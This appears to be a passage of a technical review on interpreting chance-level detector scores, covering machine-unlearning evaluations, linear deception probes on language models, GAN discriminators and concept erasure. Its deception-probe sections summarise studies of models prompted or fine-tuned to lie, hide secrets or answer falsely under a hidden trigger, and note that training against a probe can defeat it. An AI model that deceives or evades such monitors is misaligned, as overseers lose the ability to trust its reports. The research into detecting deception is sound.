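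A constant model gives the same confidence whether or not it trained on the image, so the leakage attack does no better than chance. But a retrained model's confidence varies from image to image, so the distance attack should be right almost every time. Of the measures based on membership inference discussed here, only the comparison with a retrained model would reliably reject a collapsed model.

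The difference appears even on models that aren't broken. The table gives the attacks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two unlearning methods. ℓ1-sparse sets the smallest weights to zero and then trains on the retain set. Scrub trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set but diverge from them on the forget set. The "mixed" targets combine images that an ordinary attack identifies easily with images that it doesn't, and their leakage figures cover only the easily identified images.

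| Method | Target images | Leakage attack | Distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | One class | 51.7% | 65.6% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Mixed | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| Scrub | One class | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| Scrub | Mixed | 65.5% | 67.4% |

On the mixed targets, the ℓ1-sparse model is the easier of the two to tell from a retrained model. Someone who ran only the leakage attack would still prefer ℓ1-sparse, because the attack does barely better than guessing on it.

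Naderloui and colleagues also measured accuracy on the retain-set images that models tend to memorise, which are usually odd or hard to classify. A retrained model labelled 96.2% of them correctly. The ℓ1-sparse model labelled only 45.1% correctly, the lowest of the four methods, although its accuracy on ordinary test images was 88.4%, just over two points below the retrained model's. This loss of accuracy on unusual images may be part of the reason the ℓ1-sparse model was both harder to attack and less like a retrained model.

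They tuned every method to match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test data, so the experiments contain no collapsed models and the prediction about a constant model remains untested. The distance attack also detected every method they tried. Like FADE, it rejects approximate unlearning in general, so it is good at excluding broken models but little help in choosing among the others.

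### A random network as the reference

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023) wanted a score that doesn't require retraining. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, they use a network with random weights as the reference. Their zero-retrain-forgetting score is

ZRF = 1 − average over the forget set of JS(unlearned model's output, random network's output)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A score near 1 means the model's predictions on the forget set look like those of a network that has learned nothing.

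This reverses the purpose of the comparison. Replace the unlearned model with a copy of the random network, and the score is exactly 1. A retrained model will usually score lower, because it can still recognise things it hasn't seen. Suppose that there are ten classes and that the random network gives each a probability of 0.1. A retrained classifier that sees a forgotten photo of a cat and is certain that it's a cat has a divergence of 0.76 from the random network, so it scores 0.24. A model with uniform outputs scores 1. (A model that always answers "cat" with full confidence also gets 0.24, so the score doesn't favour every kind of broken model.)

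Chundawat and colleagues' unlearning method uses the same idea. A "student" model learns to imitate the random network on the forget set and a competent one on the retain set. *RULER* (2026) tested an adapted version, which learns the retain set from its true labels instead. This version passed the checks based on the model's outputs for all three sizes of forget set. When the forget set was 1% of the data, however, a measure based on the model's internal representations showed that this version had pushed the forget examples further from the retain examples than any of four other methods had. *RULER* interprets this as less of the forget set remaining in the model. It could equally be a trace of the unlearning, since retraining has no objective that would push those examples away.

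### What to do when retraining is too expensive

All of the comparisons except the zero-retrain-forgetting score require a suitable reference model, which for a large language model is usually too expensive to train. The stronger tests need more than one retrained model. For 1,200 target images, RULI takes about 36 times as much compute as training a single shadow model, and Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA would take about 270 times as much.

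Benchmarks avoid retraining from scratch by teaching the model the forget set during fine-tuning. TOFU's questions are about invented authors who don't appear in the original language model's training data, so its reference model needs only five passes over a few thousand questions. This doesn't help a developer whose model learned someone's personal data during its main training, because no earlier version of the model lacks that data.

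Maini and colleagues' figures suggest that the model from before fine-tuning is a poor reference, although using it requires no retraining. Neither it nor the retrained models had seen the forget set, yet comparing them on the forget questions gave p-values of 0.003, 0.030 and 0.165 for the three sizes of forget set. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it would count as different from a retrained model for two of the three sizes. On the retain questions, which only the retrained models had learned, the p-values were around 10⁻³¹.

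Another option is to test the unlearning method on a small model and assume the result holds for a large one. Tu and colleagues found that their metric ranked methods in the same order across datasets, dataset sizes and model designs, so small experiments may be enough for choosing a method. But they tested only image classifiers, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that a particular run on a large language model went well. One reason for caution is that, in the LUME experiments, the same settings broke one model by epoch 7 and barely affected another.

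Without a retrained model for reference, an evaluator using a membership inference attack usually has to assume that one would have scored 0.5. On mismatched data like BookMIA's, that assumption can lead the evaluator to prefer a model with uniform outputs over one that has really forgotten.

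## What does a deception probe at chance show?

An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret for a deception probe than for a membership inference attack, because an evaluator of unlearning knows which examples are in the forget set, but nobody has a similar list of a model's deceptive responses. The probe may score at chance because the model isn't deceiving anyone or is too damaged to deceive. The model's activations may also have shifted away from those the probe was trained on, the labels may be wrong, or there may be too few deceptive responses to measure.

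### How one probe works

Several later studies have reused a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Like the probe by Natarajan and colleagues, it is a logistic regression trained on facts that each appear twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be dishonest.

For a token with activation vector *h*, the probe's score is

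*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score measures how far the activations lie along a single direction, which is why people call the probe linear. A response's score is the average over its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues flagged responses whose probe scores exceeded a cut-off, which was meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses to everyday instructions. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens pooled across the ordinary responses. When they set it from the average score of each response, as the original paper describes, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test. The original cut-off must therefore have been too low, and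 would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

### The same probe on different lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues created *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran probes on four parts of that benchmark with the language model Mistral Small 24B. The table gives their results for a logistic regression probe at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The probe flagged a response if it put the probability of deception above 0.5.

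| What the model does | AUC | Share of lies flagged | AUC of a new probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about weapons | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The probe did well on one kind of lie and ranked another almost backwards. Someone who saw only the average of the four AUCs, 0.46, might conclude that the probe found nothing.

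The last column shows that the model did contain information that separates the two groups. To get these figures, Moustafa and colleagues followed each response with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and filled in the answer "No". They trained a new probe on the activations at the end of this exchange, using half of the responses, and tested it on the other half. Its success doesn't prove that the information was about deception, because a probe trained this way can use any difference between the groups.

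A probe can also do well for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They paired each character's false answer with a true answer that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUC of 0.862. But the system prompts differed too, so the probe could have been detecting the prompt. With both answers placed after each character's own prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438.

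One of their further tests suggests that the probe may have learned to detect disobedience. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and gave the probe two answers: "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Over many such pairs, the AUC was 0.170, so the probe usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. Its training data makes disobedience easy to confuse with deception, because the facts in it are true, and a model that states one after being told to be dishonest is disobeying.

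When the true and false answers both come after the flat-earther's prompt, the true answer disobeys it. Truth and obedience then push the probe's score in opposite directions, and their effects may partly cancel, giving an AUC near 0.5. Von Klinski and colleagues trained another probe on data that included wrong answers that follow instructions. It had an AUC of 0.976 on the same answers, so the model's activations did differ between true and false answers.

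Fine-tuning can also make lies harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues asked models "did you lie in the last message?" and ran a probe on the activations at the yes or no answer. When they told a model in its system prompt to hide that it knew the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. On models fine-tuned to hide things, its median balanced accuracy was 0.65, even though they trained a new copy of the probe on each model. They attribute the drop for the gender secret to fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe already scored 0.50 on the prompted version, so the kind of lie was enough to explain that probe's failure. Training a model against a probe, or erasing the probe's direction from the activations, can also make the probe's score uninformative.

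### When a false statement isn't deception

A chance-level AUC can also be the right result if the responses labelled deceptive aren't actually deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player who bluffs is doing this, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads others by instinct. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, an evaluator could change what the user appears to believe and see whether the model adapts.

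Role-play is another difficulty, because a model that plays a liar may be writing fiction at the user's request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the system prompts in MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another case, a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question and demanded a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, then told the user it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. An automatic check that looked only at the letter would label this deception.

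A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When Gemini was playing the MASK characters, though, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

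Ordinary labelling mistakes add to this. Cooney and colleagues checked the part of *Liars' Bench* that uses questions about weapons, with another model as the judge. The judge disagreed with 13% of the labels on "honest" responses and 34% of those on "lies". If a share *a* of the honest labels and a share *b* of the lie labels are wrong, and the mislabelled responses otherwise resemble the group they belong to, then

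measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With these two shares, the factor is 0.53, and a perfect probe would get an AUC of about 0.77. Random mistakes at this rate would therefore hide about half of a probe's margin over chance, but they can't reduce a good probe to chance. That would take a more systematic labeling error, such as a whole set of "lies" that the model believes.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) may describe such a case, though its detector uses the model's confidence rather than its activations. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. One of them, a version of Qwen2.5 72B, gave its false answers an average probability of 0.866 of being correct. Three confidence scores separated its false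 answers from correct ones with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as though it believes the false answers, but they note that such confidence reports don't verify an internal belief. The model wasn't broken, because they required at least 90% accuracy on prompts without the trigger.

### Too damaged to deceive

The deception probe experiments described here used working models, so the claim that a broken model would pass rests on argument rather than experiment. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behaviour. They point out that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone. If a model answers every question with "the the the", assuming that it believes Paris is the capital of France doesn't help predict anything it does. It therefore makes no sense to call its output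 honest or deceptive.

They also imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Some might look like strategic deception, and a person who knew the facts could catch them. But a probe couldn't learn to detect them, since nothing inside the table distinguishes the stored lies from the other entries.

Real damage is a matter of degree. The SHA256 model from the SemEval competition had lost most of its general knowledge but still answered questions about the retain set, so it could presumably have lied about those documents. Weaker models also seem harder to probe. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models that they had prompted to lie, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.95 on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Probes might likewise do worse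 on a partly damaged model, but this evidence is indirect because none of the models tested was a damaged copy of another.

To rule out this explanation, an evaluator needs evidence that the model can hold a belief and act on it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender, female or male, and to deny knowing it. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one model used the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On questions outside its training data where gender mattered only indirectly, the version based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, which a model that produced noise couldn't do.

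### No deceptive responses, no AUC

Computing an AUC requires pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. If no response is deceptive, there are no pairs, and the AUC is 0/0. If a script replaces missing values with 0.5, the model would pass even though nothing was measured.

Asad and colleagues gave three models 100 scenarios about ethically charged decisions. When the prompts didn't request a false answer, a separate judge model flagged at most one response per model as deceptive. With one deceptive response and 96 honest ones, the AUC is the share of honest responses that the detector scores below the deceptive one. If the detector is guessing, the AUC is about equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

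Asad and colleagues omit any group with fewer than ten usable responses from their table comparing belief reports in different contexts. The same minimum for each class would be sensible for an AUC, but ten is still few. With ten deceptive and ten honest responses, chance alone moves the AUC at least 0.26 away from 0.5 about one time in twenty.

A broken model would tend to produce this shortage. Asad and colleagues instructed their judge to label a response as non-deceptive when the evidence was insufficient, so it should give most nonsense that label, and the model's deception rate would be near zero. Other studies first check that the model can answer the questions correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times under the default assistant prompt and discard it if the model's answer is wrong. If all five answers have to be right, about one question in 32 would remain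 for a model that answers yes or no at random.

Cooney and colleagues excluded one of their fine-tuned models because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. They were right to exclude it, since a missing score is different from a score of 0.5.

### Alarms at a fixed cut-off

A developer who monitors a model in use will usually count alarms, which doesn't require labels. Suppose damage gives a model the same activation vector *h*\* for every token. Every response then gets the same score, *w* · *h*\* + *b*, so the AUC is 0.5. With a cut-off of 2, the probe flags nothing if that score is 1.4 and everything if it is 2.6. The balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, and the two models are equally broken, but someone who counts only alarms would approve the first and reject the second.

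The probe's result depends on where the damage moves the activations. RMU, for example, pushes activations on hazardous texts towards an arbitrary point, which could be on either side of the probe's cut-off.

Alarm rates can be just as arbitrary on working models. At an earlier layer of the Mistral model, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.64 on the questions about weapons. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations, had an AUC of 0.62. The two probes ranked the responses about equally well, but the logistic regression scored 96% of the lies above the cut-off for flagging a response, while the simpler probe scored none above it.

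Resetting the cut-off using the model's own ordinary responses helps if the scores have only shifted, but not if every score is the same, because any cut-off will then flag all of the responses or none.

### Controls

Two controls rule out most of the other explanations. The model must still do ordinary tasks, and the probe must still detect known deception in this same model. Detecting it in the original model isn't enough, because fine-tuning or unlearning may have changed the activations. Training a new probe on the disputed responses gives more information. The table shows the results we would expect if the chance-level score had a single cause.

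| Cause | Ordinary tasks | Same probe on known lies by this model | New probe on the disputed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "lies" aren't deceptive | Normal | Succeeds | Chance, if the groups match otherwise |
| The model is broken | Poor | Chance, or no lies to test | Chance |
| The model's activations have moved | Normal | Fails | Succeeds |
| The probe misses this kind of lie | Normal | Succeeds | Succeeds |
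| There are too few deceptive responses | Normal | Succeeds | Too little data to train |

The known lies should be about facts the model demonstrably knows. Cooney and colleagues' prompted test, for example, keeps only trivia questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The honest and deceptive responses should also follow the same system prompt where possible, or the probe may pass the control by detecting differences between the prompts.

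A badly broken model won't follow an instruction to lie, so the evaluator can insert true and false statements into the model's side of the conversation, as von Klinski and colleagues do, and run the probe on the resulting activations. If the probe can't tell the true statements from the false ones, its failure to detect deception in the model's own responses means little. Even if it can, the model may still be broken in its later layers, which only the ordinary tasks would reveal.

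## How has collapse been prevented where models are trained against a classifier?

Evaluators of unlearning and deception usually run a detector after training. Several older methods use a detector during training and change the model until the detector does no better than chance. A constant output would often meet that goal immediately, so these methods had to be designed to rule it out. Some compare the output with real data, some also train the model on a useful task, and some allow only the smallest change that meets the goal. Researchers who edit language models this way also damage a copy at random to check whether the intended edit has a different effect.

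### Matching real data

A generative adversarial network has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, for example, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train the discriminator *D* to maximise the following quantity and the generator to minimise it:

*V* = average over real pictures of log *D*(*x*) + average over generated pictures of log(1 − *D*(*x*))

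Let *a* be the probability of picture *x* in the real data and *b* its probability under the generator. The picture then contributes *a* log *D* + *b* log(1 − *D*) to *V*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*/*D* = *b*/(1 − *D*), so the best discriminator is

*D*\*(*x*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A picture three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets a value of 0.75. If the generator matches the real data exactly, *a* equals *b* for every picture, and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The converse also holds, because with the best discriminator *V* equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated pictures, and that divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

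A broken generator fails against the best discriminator. For example, if it produces the same grey square every time, the discriminator gives that square a value near 0, because real data almost never contains it. The real pictures are the reference for comparison here, as a retrained model's outputs are in unlearning.

All of this depends on having the best discriminator. A discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for every picture gives *V* = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 against any generator, the same value as a perfect match. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that an imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence. For a constant 1/2 that bound is zero, and the divergence between any two distributions is always at least zero. A discriminator can also be weak because it receives too little information. If it receives only the average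 brightness of each picture, a generator of plain grey squares could keep it at 1/2 by matching the distribution of average brightness in real photographs.

The discriminator also has to keep up with the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator and gives the same output for many different random inputs. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by always producing the picture that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Once the discriminator trains on that repeated picture, it learns to reject it. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists this kind of collapse as a limitation.

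### Turning the discriminator into a test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) uses a classifier to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester labels one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers on *n* held-out examples follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. The accuracy is then roughly normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation is 0.016, and the accuracy exceeds 0.526 by chance only 5% of the time.

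Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the probability that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.52, their formula gives about 35% with 1,000 held-out examples and 99% with 10,000. If the classifier misses the difference altogether, its true accuracy is 0.5 and more test data won't help.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on generators of bedroom and face pictures. Classifiers given the raw pixels detected even good-looking generated pictures almost perfectly, because all the generated pictures contained checkerboard-like patterns. When the researchers instead gave the classifiers features from a network trained on natural photographs, the scores began to separate good generators from poor ones. The distance attack in RULI was too sensitive in the same way.

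### Hiding an attribute without losing the task

Suppose a bank wants to predict people's income without using their gender. It can train an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a list of numbers called a representation, until an adversary can't predict gender from that list. Researchers use the same technique to hide where data came from, such as which hospital took a scan, hoping that a model will then work on data from new sources.

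This detector compares two groups of examples on one model, so there is no real data to expose a collapse. An encoder that gives everybody the same representation hides gender perfectly. Designers therefore add the loss on the task, and the encoder minimises

(loss on the task) − ρ × (adversary's loss)

where ρ sets how much weight hiding gets. A constant representation does as well as possible on the second term, but it allows only a constant prediction of income, which makes the first term large.

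Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a minimum cost for hiding the attribute. Let *p*₀ be the share of men with a high income and *p*₁ the share of women. If the representation carries no information about gender, any classifier that uses it must predict a high income for the same share *r* of both groups. Its error rate is then at least |*r* − *p*₀| among men and |*r* − *p*₁| among women, because it predicts too many or too few high incomes. Whatever *r* is, these distances add up to at least the distance between *p*₀ and *p*₁:

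error among men + error among women ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁|

In the US census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.197. The table shows Zhao and Gordon's results as they increased ρ. The last row gives calculated values for a classifier that always predicts a low income.

| Weight on hiding gender (ρ) | Gap between the groups' predicted high-income shares | Sum of the two error rates |
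|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |
| Constant prediction | 0 | 0.423 |

Raising ρ to 5 removed most of the gap and increased errors only slightly. Raising it further to 50 barely changed the gap but moved errors more than halfway from their original level to that of a constant prediction. A task loss therefore prevents collapse only if it has enough weight.

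It also stops working when the attribute and the label coincide. If all the men and none of the women had high incomes, the bound would be 1. A constant prediction reaches that bound, since it is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. No classifier that treats the groups equally could do better, so the task loss would not push the encoder toward a useful representation rather than a constant one.

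### The smallest change that hides a concept

Concept erasure removes a concept, such as gender or part of speech, from representations that a trained model has already computed. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), use a criterion called linear guardedness, which requires that no linear predictor of the concept from the representation do better than the best constant prediction under any convex loss, including the usual ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently, when every component of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

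They consider edits of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b*, where *P* is a matrix and *b* a vector. If Σ is the matrix of covariances between the representation and the concept, an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when *P*Σ = 0. Belrose and colleagues call this a very weak condition, and *P* = 0 meets it by replacing every representation with the same vector. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) instead chooses the *P* and *b* that minimise

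average of ‖*r*(*x*) − *x*‖², subject to Cov(*r*(*X*), *Z*) = 0

where *X* is the representation and *Z* the concept. The solution has three steps. LEACE rescales the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. A concept with two values requires removing only one direction. The language model BERT represents each word as 768 numbers. If none of them is redundant, the average squared change in the rescaled coordinates is 1 for LEACE and 768 for a constant.

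This rule excludes the constant answer even when no task is specified. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Even the smallest permitted change can remove all the information in a representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept is a vector with as many independent components as the representation. The only edit that meets the condition is then *P* = 0, so LEACE returns the same vector for every input.

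Small edits can also add up. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of seven language models, comparing LEACE, an older method called SAL, and the removal of random directions. The table gives the loss for four of the models, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is a baseline that predicts tokens from their overall frequency, ignoring context.

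| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Frequency baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

After LEACE, Pythia 12B and two of the other three Pythia models predicted text worse than the frequency baseline. These models were broken by any ordinary standard, even though each layer had received the smallest edit that met the criterion.

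### Random damage as a control

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the random-removal control in *Amnesic Probing*. To test whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, they removed the property from its representations and measured how far its accuracy fell. Almost any edit lowers accuracy, so they also measured the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They conclude that the model uses the property only when removing it lowers accuracy more than the random removal does.

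Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats until a new classifier does about as well as always guessing the most common label. This stopping rule is a chance-level detector test, and INLP can pass it by removing everything.

To remove dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, INLP removed 820 directions from a BERT representation that has only 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 56.98% to 4.67%, and removing random directions as a control also reduced it to exactly 4.67%. With no information left, the model presumably predicted the same word every time. Judged by the probe alone, the removal would have looked successful, but the control shows that the damage wasn't specific to grammar.

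*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with the words visible to the model. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

| Method and property | Directions removed | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, dependency labels | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
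| INLP, detailed parts of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| INLP, broad parts of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| LEACE, dependency labels | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| LEACE, detailed parts of speech | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| LEACE, broad parts of speech | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two rows, random removal did more harm than targeted removal. This is probably because removing 779 random directions eliminates all 768 dimensions and removing 765 leaves only three, while the directions INLP chose may have overlapped and so eliminated fewer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that these two rows are not evidence that the model uses the properties. With LEACE, random removal did little harm, so most of the damage came from the particular directions LEACE removed.

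As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the removed property back as an explicit label and retrained the later layers. If the edit removed only that property, accuracy should recover. For broad parts of speech in the hidden-word experiment, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. For dependency labels, it reached only 20.5%, because the edit had also destroyed much other information.

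### What concept erasure can do now

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear guardedness guarantees an AUC of exactly 0.5 for a linear probe trained on the same data as the eraser, so that score is no evidence about new data or other detectors. They used LEACE to hide attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces. On new photographs, linear attackers had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

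They also found a tradeoff like the one Zhao and Gordon describe. Hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays might want to reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. In their data, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Any linear score that detects collapsed lungs equally well with and without a tube must therefore be higher on average for images with a tube, and LEACE removes that difference. It lowered the AUC of a linear test for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

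The alternative from He and colleagues removes only the differences between tube and no-tube images that have the same diagnosis. It kept the AUC for detecting collapsed lungs at 0.865. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect tubes about equally well after either method, with AUCs of 0.767 and 0.771, so the extra damage from LEACE did not hide the tubes any better from this attacker. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tries to prevent such damage by requiring LEACE to leave the covariance with the task label unchanged. On the X-rays, though, this requirement barely improved the performance of retrained linear classifiers.

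Hiding a concept from nonlinear detectors is harder than hiding it from linear ones. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could do it in general without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) later described a method that brought the nonlinear classifiers tested close to chance on several datasets. The method minimises a measure of nonlinear dependence on the concept and includes a term that preserves information about the task. In six comparisons, the best earlier method left the detector 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

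Akbari and colleagues plot task accuracy against the detector's accuracy throughout the erasure. The curves show collapse that a detector score alone would not reveal. On GPT-2 representations, two earlier methods had reduced accuracy at predicting people's professions to near chance.

### Using these devices in unlearning tests

In unlearning, the retain term during training and the utility floor afterwards already serve as forms of the task loss. They protect only what they measure, so SHA256's model kept the retain documents but lost most of its general knowledge. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses a broader requirement: a decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the edited one and the value of the concept, which is impossible if the edited representation is a constant. The nearest equivalent for an unlearned model would be to compare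 its outputs with the original model's on a wide range of unrelated text.

The least-change rule is harder to carry over. KL regularisation also penalises change, but it didn't prevent collapse in the LUME tests. LEACE makes the smallest change that hides the concept, whereas gradient ascent with KL regularisation keeps raising the forget loss after the attack has reached chance. A developer could imitate LEACE by saving the model at regular intervals and, among the versions on which the attack is near chance, keeping the one that differs least from the original on unrelated text. This would reject a collapsed model if a less damaged version also passed. To avoid selecting a version on which the attack's AUC is only passing through 0.5, the developer would need an attack that detects unusually high losses as well as unusually low ones.

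The random-damage control applies most directly. An evaluator could apply the same unlearning method, with the same settings, to a different set of documents, and then attack the original forget set. This run did not target the forget set, so the attack should still succeed. If the attack falls to chance, the method is probably damaging the whole model. Gradient ascent would probably fail this control, given the damage it did to the retain set in the LUME tests. But a model can pass the control and still be useless. Removing parts of speech made Pythia 12B worse than the frequency baseline, even though removing random directions did almost no harm.

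Another test, suggested by Elazar and colleagues' second control, is to put a forgotten passage in the prompt and ask a question about it. A model that only lacks the knowledge should be able to answer from the passage, but one that can no longer process the topic would still fail. This could help interpret results like those for RMU, where accuracy near 25% on hazardous questions fits either explanation.

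## How can a weak detector be told apart from a model with nothing to detect?

A detector that scores at chance on an unlearned model may also have scored at chance on the original model, in which case the score is no evidence of forgetting. To check, an evaluator has to run the same detector on models where the right answer is known, with enough examples to tell an AUC of 0.5 from one of 0.55.

### Attacks that fail before any unlearning

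Membership inference attacks on language models are often weak detectors. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. No attack exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub, where the AUC reached about 0.7. On the largest model, the plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 across the whole collection. Reading that score as a sign of forgetting would imply that the model had forgotten all of its training data, even though it had not undergone any unlearning.

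One reason is that a Pythia model is trained on most texts about once, among billions of words, so each text leaves little trace. When Duan and colleagues attacked other models that had been trained on the same data repeatedly, the AUC rose with the number of repetitions. Unseen texts also overlap with training texts. In the average unseen Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data. Some earlier work had reported much higher scores, but its unseen texts were newer than its training texts, a mismatch like the one in BookMIA.

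All five attacks used little compute, so a stronger one might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. LiRA trains extra models with and without each example to learn how the example's loss differs between them. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When a model made a single pass over a standard amount of web text for its size, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Doubling the number of extra models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeated passes over the same text had a larger effect, raising the AUC on a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. So the five attacks probably missed some traces, but a model that has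 processed each text once has few traces to find.

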